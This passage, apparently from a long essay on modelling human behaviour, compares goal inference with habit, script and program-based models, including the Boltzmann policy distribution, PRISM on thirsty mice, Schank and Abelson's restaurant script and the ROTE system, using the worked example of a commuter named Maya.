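An observer can also allow for consistent mistakes without deciding what causes them. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes and takes a longer one four days in a row. A softmax model treats mistakes as independent, so it still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day if the observer knows that the person only wants to get to work.

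Their solution is to apply the softmax to whole policies instead of single actions:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the total reward a person can expect from following policy π. The person in effect picks one policy and keeps to it, so each action helps the observer work out which one. The researchers also give more initial weight to policies under which the person nearly always takes the same action in the same situation.

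We can apply this to the driver who ignores the new shortcut. Suppose he follows one of two policies, taking the old route on 95% of mornings or taking the shortcut on 95% of mornings. The observer scores each policy by its average value for one trip, with β at 1 and the earlier figures for time and the view. The table gives the probability that he enjoys the view.

| Mornings on the old route | Softmax over actions | Softmax over policies |
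|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 49% | 29% |
| 2 | 95% | 41% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 42% |
| 50 | over 99.99% | 42% |

After two mornings the observer is fairly sure which policy he follows, so further mornings add almost nothing. The observer therefore doesn't count the same habit as new evidence every day. The observer's predictions also improve. For someone who wants only to save time, the predicted chance of taking the old route rises from 11% before the first trip to 91% after two.

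The result depends on how the model penalizes a lasting mistake. If the observer adds up the value of five trips instead of using one, a policy that wastes three minutes every morning becomes so unlikely that the probability that the view explains Maya's route is again over 99.99% by Friday. Laidlaw and Dragan's J is a total over time, so their model accommodates quirks that lose little value, such as always walking round an obstacle on the right, more easily than those that lose a lot. The model also doesn't use what someone did before the observer began watching, so Maya's six years of left turns wouldn't make another one more likely, whereas in the hybrid they would.

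The researchers tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Each model predicted a player's next action from the game so far, in three kitchen layouts. The ordinary softmax model did no better than random guessing in any layout. The policy model did nearly as well as a program trained to imitate other people's play in the same kitchens, although its only human data came from the game it was predicting, which lasted about three minutes. It had learned from 50,000 simulated policies that earned the game's reward reasonably well. When players kept repeating the same poor move, the policy model began to predict that move, while the softmax model kept predicting a different one.

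This is strong evidence that people's mistakes in the game are consistent, but it doesn't show that the mistakes are habits. A player might misunderstand the rules or deliberately follow a mediocre strategy.

They also trained computer players to cooperate with each model of a human, then paired them with a program that imitated real players, not with real people. Players trained with the policy model consistently did better than those trained with the softmax model. Surprisingly, letting the computer players remember their partner's earlier moves made little difference, though the researchers suspect this is because players with memory are hard to train.

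Laidlaw and Dragan leave the inference of unknown rewards to future work. They argue that if the softmax can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the correct reward from behaviour. Skalse and Abate's theorem allows exceptions to this argument when people's most common actions are the right ones, but the argument applies to players who keep making the same bad move.

A smaller change to the softmax would allow for people being more reliable in some situations than in others. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the single β with a function β(s) that can differ between states. An observer could use a low β for Maya's junction and a higher one elsewhere. But even a β of zero gives a wrong turn only a 50% chance, and a negative β would imply that she prefers worse outcomes at that junction.

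### What is normal for one person

Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger tested whether human observers make a similar adjustment. In one experiment, people quickly learned an agent's peculiar way of moving and disregarded it when they inferred the agent's goal. In another, people explained an agent's extra movements in their own words. Whether they mentioned a goal depended on how efficient the movement was for that agent, not on how efficient the path was in itself.

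This is a useful correction to the maze experiments, in which a detour counted as evidence of a goal no matter who made it. But a personal baseline could also hide a goal. If someone stops at the same desk every day because he wants to talk to the person who sits there, an observer who treats the stop as part of his usual walk will miss that goal.

Knowing what someone normally does also doesn't show what would change their behavior. If the desk moved, a man who stopped there out of habit might still stop in the old place, while a man who stopped to see a friend at the desk would go to the new one. The hybrid model predicts this difference because its planner responds to the move and its stored values don't. A baseline for wasted movement would need another rule to predict it.

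### Goals that change with experience

Computer scientists have applied a related idea to animals. Standard reward inference assumes one unchanging reward function, which is a poor fit for a mouse that looks for water, drinks and then goes home. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) models an animal as switching between several reward functions. According to *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026), the chance of a switch in that method depends only on the current goal, so the method can't represent a growing thirst.

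Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, introduced SWIRL, a reward-inference method that lets an animal's past decisions and surroundings affect both its rewards and its policy. They report that SWIRL described the behavior of simulated and real animals better than models without history, and say it was the first such model to let history affect both rewards and policy.

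Much of this work uses the same recordings of ten thirsty mice, which explored a dark labyrinth for seven hours. One of the labyrinth's 127 locations supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds, so whether a mouse should go there depends on when it last drank as well as where it is. SWIRL handles this by including recent locations in the current state, but the number of states grows very quickly as more locations are included. Including two locations instead of one raises it from 127 to 16,129.

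Sheng and colleagues' method, PRISM, uses a small neural network to summarise the whole path so far and estimate which goal the mouse is pursuing at each step. The researchers divided the recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps and tested the predictions on stretches they hadn't used for training. PRISM had a log-likelihood of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are averages per step, as their size suggests, PRISM typically gave the mouse's actual moves a probability of about 52%, compared with about 48% for SWIRL. The gain is modest, but the three goals PRISM found are easy to interpret as seeking water, going home and exploring.

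The researchers also simulated an agent that gives up on its goal after meeting enough barriers. Each barrier raised the chance of giving up by 15 percentage points, to a maximum of 90%. PRISM's estimate of the agent's goal followed this hidden build-up of frustration. The older method, which has no memory, predicted the moves almost as well but was less accurate about what the agent wanted after it gave up. As with the navigation app that sends the commuter along scenic roads, a method can predict behavior well and still be wrong about what someone wants.

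Although these methods use history, PRISM still treats every step as softmax-rational for one of its reward functions. In the model, history changes which goal the mouse has, but doesn't make it repeat an action that no longer serves any goal. Suppose the researchers moved the water. If the mouse found the new supply but still sometimes ran to the old location, PRISM could explain those runs only as noise or as a goal of visiting that location. It might similarly mistake Maya's habit for a desire to be at an empty office on weekday mornings.

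### The price of more explanations

Each of these additions gives the observer another way to explain the same action. Suppose that after the move Maya turns left on 80% of mornings. With the same stored values as before, the hybrid fits this equally well if β is 0.29 and w is 0.26, or if β is 1 and w is 0.43. A pure planner also fits if β is 1 and the old office is worth 1.4 more to her than the new one. Counting left turns can't distinguish these explanations, and adding a tendency to repeat allows still more. This is a small, practical case of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't separate what someone wants from how they pursue it.

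Daw and colleagues could estimate their model's parameters because the task kept changing the payoffs and the researchers knew the goal. Even under these conditions, they used about 200 rounds per person to fit seven parameters. An onlooker who saw Maya make one turn each working day would need about ten months to see 200 turns, and her circumstances might hardly vary in that time.

Adding goals raises the same problem. PRISM's predictions improved as Sheng and colleagues allowed it more goals, though the gains levelled off from four goals onward. They chose three partly because the labyrinth offers two obvious goals, drinking and going home, and exploring could be the third. This choice is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of mice and labyrinths as well as on the recordings.

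It is also unclear when the observer should stop adding kinds of control. Gershman and colleagues mention Pavlovian responses, in which a cue that predicts something good or bad triggers a reaction whether or not the reaction helps. A repeated turn might also come from a stored sequence of actions, an alternative named in the title of *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*. An observer who allowed for all of these would learn very little from seeing one left turn.

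Extra parameters therefore help mainly when the observer has separate evidence about them. A passenger who knows that Maya has driven this way for six years, and can see that she is rehearsing a presentation, has reason to expect habit before she reaches the junction. A stranger at the roadside knows neither, and could put the chance of an errand anywhere from 11% to 68%, depending on the starting probability they choose for habit.

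## Models that treat behaviour as a script or program

A stranger who knows only how restaurants work can predict much of what a diner will do in one. The diner will sit down before ordering and pay before leaving. A habit model would need her history to predict this, and inverse planning would need a list of her possible goals.

### The restaurant script

Roger Schank and Robert Abelson wanted computers to understand stories. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975), they used scripts to represent knowledge of everyday situations and plans to represent knowledge of new ones. They developed both ideas in a 1977 book. Bower and colleagues give a version of the book's restaurant script.

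The script lists props, such as a menu and a bill, as well as roles. Its entry conditions are that the customer is hungry and has money. Its four scenes are entering, ordering, eating and leaving. Each action makes the next one possible, so the cook can't prepare the food until someone has brought the order. At the end, the customer is no longer hungry and has less money, and the owner has more money.

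A script can branch. Schank notes that a customer may order from a waiter or pick up food at a cafeteria counter, and may pay at the till or put the meal on an account. The branches meet again at eating and paying, which he regards as defining the script. A reader also has to recognise when the script applies, because a story about delivering fuel oil to a restaurant shouldn't lead them to expect a menu.

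A program with a script can work out things that a story leaves unsaid. The Poplog website describes a well-known example from SAM, a program Schank and Abelson developed. In the story, Joe orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. SAM inferred that Joe hadn't eaten the hamburger, and could explain this by pointing to where the events departed from the script.

People fill gaps in a similar way. When Bower and colleagues tested students' memory for stories about routine activities, the students tended to confuse actions the story stated with actions the script only implied. If a story gave the actions in a scrambled order, students tended to recall them in the usual one. They remembered routine actions less well than departures from the script that affected someone's goal. The experiments used written stories, so they are only indirect evidence about what people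 expect when they watch someone.

Scripts of this kind are still connected to goals. As Bower and colleagues explain the theory, a hungry person searches memory for a script that normally ends with not being hungry, then meets its entry conditions, perhaps by finding some cash. An observer can reverse this reasoning and conclude that someone who walks into a restaurant probably wants to eat. The observer infers one goal from the whole script, without having to find a reason for each action.

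Other behaviour doesn't fit any script. In one of Schank's examples, John wants to become chief supervisor at the plant and decides to get some arsenic. Nobody has a script for this, but readers quickly see what he is planning. In *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, Schank and Abelson accept that programmers could never supply a script for every story. They suggest that people develop scripts for situations they meet often, such as being stopped by police for speeding, and use more general planning for the rest.

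### Roles and institutions

Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025), in *The Institutional Stance*, argue that people have two intuitive theories of social life. People use the mentalistic stance to explain freely chosen actions by a person's mental states, and the institutional stance to explain what someone does in a role, such as waiter or judge, by the role's rules. Jara-Ettinger and Dunham propose that people use something like a grammar to combine roles into models of whole institutions, which lets them quickly work out how a social group is organised. They think this ability appears early in childhood and that other social species have only its precursors.

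Some evidence suggests that roles guide expectations quickly. In *Roles guide rapid inferences about agent knowledge and behavior*, Aaron Baker (not the Baker of the maze experiments), Dunham and Jara-Ettinger had people read short passages at their own pace. Naming someone's role affected what readers expected the person to do and know. When events didn't fit the role, readers reported more surprise and were more likely to misremember what had happened.

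Silicon Canals, a news site, reports on a later paper by the same three researchers. In one of the paper's stories, someone needs a truck moved and complains to a person who doesn't own it. Readers took about 213 milliseconds longer over the last few words when the truck's owner and the person hearing the complaint were both customers than when both were postal workers. That figure is an average over three such stories. Presumably postal workers can answer for each other's trucks because they all represent the post office, while customers have no such responsibility for each other.

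These results show that roles matter to observers, but they do not show that observers who think about roles stop thinking about minds. Readers used the role to infer what a mechanic or a doctor knows, and such knowledge is a mental state.

Ullman and Bass make a similar distinction when they compare the institutional stance with their own view. A bank may determine what its staff should want and believe at work, they say, but a customer who relies on this still attributes wants and beliefs to the staff. They propose instead that observers often see only a script, with no mental states behind it.

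The two views can lead to different predictions. If the barista's café runs out of milk, an onlooker who sees only a script might expect her to keep asking about milk, while one who thinks about her role would expect her to stop, because her job is to serve people what they order.

Roles can also make it harder to infer what a person wants. A waiter who recommends the fish may like it himself or may be following the manager's instructions, and an observer can't tell which from the recommendation alone.

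Roles and shared scripts can help an observer predict what strangers will do, but they don't predict Maya's left turn, because it isn't part of any role and other drivers may not share it. To predict it from a script, the observer would need one written specifically for her.

### Programs written by a language model

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write such scripts as short computer programs. In its opening example, a driver can predict a pedestrian at a crossing from the rule "wait for the green light, then go", without knowing where the pedestrian is heading or why.

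Their system is called ROTE, short for "Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables". It describes a person or robot as a *finite-state machine*, which has a few internal states, a rule for acting in each state and a rule for moving between them. Many video-game guards work this way. A guard patrols a border until an intruder appears, and then gives chase. ROTE predicts an agent's next action as follows:

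1. A language model reads a record of what the agent has seen and done. In some versions it first summarises the record in words.
2. The language model writes 30 programs in Python, a common programming language, that might have produced those actions.
3. Each program gets a starting weight, which is the probability that the language model gave to that exact text when writing it.
4. ROTE runs each program on the situations in the record. If the program predicted the action that the agent took, the action gets a probability of 1 − ε. Otherwise it gets ε / (n − 1), where n is the number of possible actions and ε is a small allowance for error.
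5. Bayes' rule combines the starting weights with these probabilities:

P(program | actions) ∝ P(program) × P(a₁ | o₁, program) × P(a₂ | o₂, program) × …

6. ROTE runs the programs on the present situation, adds up their weighted predictions, and chooses the most probable action.

In step 5, a₁ is the agent's first action and o₁ is what the agent could see at the time. If a program fails to predict even one of 20 actions, ROTE discards it and prompts the language model for another.

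Jha and colleagues want short programs because of Ray Solomonoff's theory that the best explanation of some data is the shortest program that generates it. ROTE's formula has no term for length, but the prompt asks for concise code, and every extra word multiplies the program's starting weight by a number below 1. A shorter program doesn't always get a higher starting weight, since a long stretch of standard code can be more probable than a brief but unusual line. In the tests, shorter programs predicted more accurately.

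ROTE's starting weights should reflect how plausible each program was before the observer saw any actions, but the language model writes the programs after reading the record of those actions. ROTE therefore uses the same evidence twice, which could make it too confident.

Unlike the softmax, ROTE treats a disastrous departure from the program as just as likely as a harmless one, because a program assigns no value to outcomes. However, a program can include a consistent mistake. Once an observer has adopted the program "take the old road" for a commuter, it predicts that he will ignore a new shortcut every day, so the observer need not infer that he prefers the old road's view.

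### Two programs for one driver

Suppose an observer begins watching Maya some time before her firm moves, and considers two programs:

- At the junction, turn left.
- At the junction, turn right on a day off, and otherwise turn left.

The first is shorter, so suppose it starts with a weight of 0.8 and the second with 0.2. Let ε be 0.1. Maya has only two possible actions, so the predicted action has a probability of 0.9 and the other has a probability of 0.1.

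On four working days she turns left. Both programs predicted this each time, so their weights don't change. Then she has a day off and turns right. The first program gave this a probability of 0.1 and the second 0.9. Multiplying these by the programs' weights gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Dividing 0.18 by the sum of the two products gives the second program a new weight of 0.69. The table also shows what happens if she turns right on another day off.

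| What the observer has seen | Weight of the longer program | Predicted chance of a right turn on the next day off |
|---|---|---|
| Four working days | 20% | 26% |
| One day off as well | 69% | 65% |
| Two days off as well | 95% | 86% |

The observer favours the shorter program until the evidence counts against it, and two of Maya's days off are enough evidence to reject it. The observer can now predict her mornings quite well without knowing that she works to the left of the junction and swims to the right.

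### Tests in a grid and a household

Jha and colleagues first tested ROTE in a 10-by-10 grid with walls and coloured blocks. An agent could stay still, move in four directions, or pick up and put down a block. The researchers wrote ten programs for the agents to follow and did not show them to ROTE. Seven used simple rules, such as going up until they hit a wall and then down, or moving around the edge. The other three planned routes, for instance to carry a green block to a corner. Each method was given 20 steps of an agent's behaviour and had to predict the agent's next action or its next ten.

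For the second test, ten people acted out the same ten scripts. They knew what each script was supposed to do but hadn't seen the code. The third test used Partnr, a simulator in which a robot helps with chores such as clearing toys from a bedroom. The methods had to predict which of 19 high-level actions the robot would take near the end of a task. A language model controlled the robot in these recordings.

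The researchers compared ROTE with AutoToM, the automated inverse-planning system, and with simply asking a language model what the agent would do next. The table gives each method's accuracy with the language model and settings that suited it best. Random guessing is a baseline.

| Behaviour to predict | Guessing | AutoToM | Asking directly | ROTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, next ten actions | 17% | 20% | 34% | 52% |
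| People acting out scripts, next ten actions | 17% | 16% | 18% | 33% |
| Household robot, one action | 5% | 5% | 33% | 54% |

ROTE did best in all three tests, though it got two-thirds of people's actions wrong. It was reliably more accurate than behaviour cloning, in which a neural network learns to imitate recorded actions.

The comparison with AutoToM is less informative than it looks. AutoToM did about as well as guessing, and with two of the three language models it got nothing right, which suggests those models couldn't carry out its steps. All three were small models from 2024. A hand-built inverse planner for the grid would have been a fairer baseline, at least for the three agents that planned their routes.

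ROTE's programs could also predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment. The researchers watched an agent for 20 steps, moved it to a different grid, and used the existing programs to predict its next ten actions. ROTE was less accurate than in the original grid but still beat the other methods. It was also faster when predicting many steps, because rerunning existing programs takes very little computation.

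ROTE might do well simply because agents repeat themselves. Its accuracy had a correlation of 0.06 with how often an agent repeated an action and 0.30 with how often the agent returned to an earlier situation. Jha and colleagues call both correlations extremely low, which is fair for the first, but the second suggests that repetition helped somewhat.

### Comparison with human predictors

The researchers also asked 25 people to predict the next five actions of the human players. Over all the tasks, ROTE predicted about as well as people. In a separate comparison using the scripted agents, the difference between ROTE and people was not statistically significant, though with groups of this size the test could have missed a real difference. People had also seen three earlier runs by the same agent, while ROTE saw only the current one.

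The averages don't show how much the results varied between tasks. ROTE was better than people at predicting repetitive movements, such as going up and down or tracing an L. People were much better at predicting a player who was collecting blocks of one colour and taking them to a corner, or one who was patrolling the grid clockwise. Patrolling is a routine with no obvious goal, so the division between routines and goals doesn't fully explain where ROTE does worse than people, as Jha and colleagues acknowledge.

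Some of ROTE's programs are not much like scripts. One published program has the agent pick up any block it is standing on and otherwise make a random move that no wall or other agent obstructs. In another case, the language model described a patrolling agent as exploring at random. A program can help predict an agent's next few steps without capturing what organises them.

The human test is also an easy case for a theory of scripts, because the researchers wrote ten scripts and told the players to follow them. The test shows that ROTE can often recover a script from an imperfect performance, but not how much of people's ordinary behaviour follows scripts, or whether ROTE could predict someone who was free to do as they liked.

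Jha and colleagues also varied how strictly the language model had to write finite-state machines. They report that the strictest version worked well for scripted agents, an intermediate one worked best for people, and strict programs did badly for the household robot. They conclude that some behaviour calls for a rigid script and some for reasoning about goals and beliefs. The results for people barely support this, since the loose, intermediate and strict versions scored 30%, 31% and 30% with the main language model. For the household robot, the loose version was clearly better with that model, at 54% to 44%, but the strict version scored highest with another.

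### Predictors learned from data

ToMnet, a network that Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced in 2018, is an older method related to behaviour cloning. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes ToMnet as a network that learns how to learn about agents. After training on the behaviour of many agents, it can use a few examples of a new agent's behaviour to predict what that agent will do.

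Such a network doesn't need a built-in assumption that agents plan. Like the networks that Schwarzer and colleagues train to infer rewards, it could learn to predict habitual behaviour from enough examples, but training it doesn't require knowing what the agents want.

Jha and colleagues based their behaviour-cloning network for the grid on ToMnet and trained it on 900 recordings of the same ten scripted agents. ROTE had only the 20 steps it was shown, but it predicted better and kept its advantage when the agents moved to a new grid. The researchers think such networks fail in new settings because they learn which actions go with which scenes, rather than the rule that produced the actions. ROTE also depends on training data, since its language model has learned from a vast amount of text and code, including many programs for moving agents around grids.

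Doering and colleagues object to learned predictors for a different reason. A network may correctly predict that someone will go to a certain café, but it can't predict what the person would do on hearing that the café had closed. ToMnet's summary of an agent may contain something like a belief about the café, but it is mixed with the rest of the summary, so nobody can change that belief alone and see how the predicted behaviour changes.

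One solution is to give a network separate parts for preferences and beliefs. One study simulated walkers in an area with 24 destinations of six types. Each walker had lasting preferences and might wrongly believe that some places were closed. One part of the network estimates a walker's preferences from ten earlier trips. Another estimates beliefs by comparing those trips with five recent ones, since someone who stops visiting a favourite place may think it has closed. A third part predicts the destination from the two estimates and the current path.

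The researchers can then edit the estimates. When they changed a walker's preferences to favour another type of place, the predicted destinations shifted to places of that type. When they marked a place as closed in the walker's beliefs, its predicted probability fell, though they describe the effect as complex. The network also predicted destinations better than one given only the current path, and about as well as a similar network that had learned about preferences and beliefs but didn't have to base its predictions on them.

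To get this, Doering and colleagues had to restore much of what ToMnet left out. Their simulated walkers acted on wants and beliefs, and took nearly the shortest path to their goals. They also trained the network on the walkers' true wants and beliefs, which no record of real people contains. They acknowledge that if behaviour doesn't come from beliefs and desires, the network has no right answer to find. If a commuter kept visiting the same café from habit, the network would infer that he preferred that café. If he broke the habit, it might infer that he believed the café had closed.

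### Predicting an action and knowing its goal

On Maya's first working day after the move, both of the observer's programs predict a left turn with a probability of 0.9. If she slips and turns left, they are right, and an inverse planner who knows that she wants to be with her colleagues is wrong. If she remembers the move and turns right, the programs are wrong. Because both gave the right turn a probability of 0.1, their weights stay the same and they predict a left turn again the next day. The observer needs a new program, but has no reason to write one until Maya's behaviour has changed. The inverse planner could have predicted the change as soon as the firm announced its move.

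The devaluation test shows how a preference for short programs can lead an observer to leave out a condition that matters later. Adams's rats all pressed the lever during training, so the program "if the lever is there, press it" fitted every one of them. After the food had made them ill, the rats with long training kept pressing, as this program predicts, but those with moderate training stopped. The program "if the food is good, press the lever" would have predicted that the second group would stop. During training, though, the food was always good, so the extra condition would have made the program longer without improving its predictions. Inverse planning makes the opposite mistake and predicts that every rat will stop.

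Jha and colleagues answer the complaint that ROTE ignores beliefs with a view they trace to Frank Ramsey and Gilbert Ryle, that to believe something is to be disposed to act in certain ways. On this view, an observer who knows the states and rules that govern someone's decisions already knows what that person believes. But a disposition also covers situations that haven't arisen. Two programs can both reproduce everything Maya has done so far yet predict different actions if the firm moved, so a program that fits her past may still describe her dispositions wrongly. The researchers accept that nobody has yet tested whether ROTE's programs match the way people reason about minds.

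A program can still include goals. Python can express any procedure, including a search for the shortest route to a green block, which three of the scripted agents use. If ROTE found such a program, its predictions would adjust when someone built a wall in the way. In principle, the same method could compare a program for a habit, such as "turn left at the junction", with one for planning, such as "find the quickest way to wherever my colleagues are". But ROTE only reports the next action, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would apply to any attempt to infer what Maya wants from the selected program.

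This matters most when the observer wants to help. Jha and colleagues suggest that caregiving robots could use programs like theirs to anticipate daily routines. If a robot has learned that an elderly man fills the kettle at four every afternoon, it can clear his path to the kitchen and put out a cup. But if the kettle breaks, a program that consists only of "at four, fill the kettle" gives the robot no reason to heat water in a pan.

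Schank and Abelson's scripts would help here because each one includes the usual result of the routine it describes. A robot with a script in which making tea ends with having tea to drink could look for another way to produce the tea. But the script gives only the routine's usual purpose. A man who fills the kettle at four out of habit may not want tea today, so the robot should ask him before heating the water.
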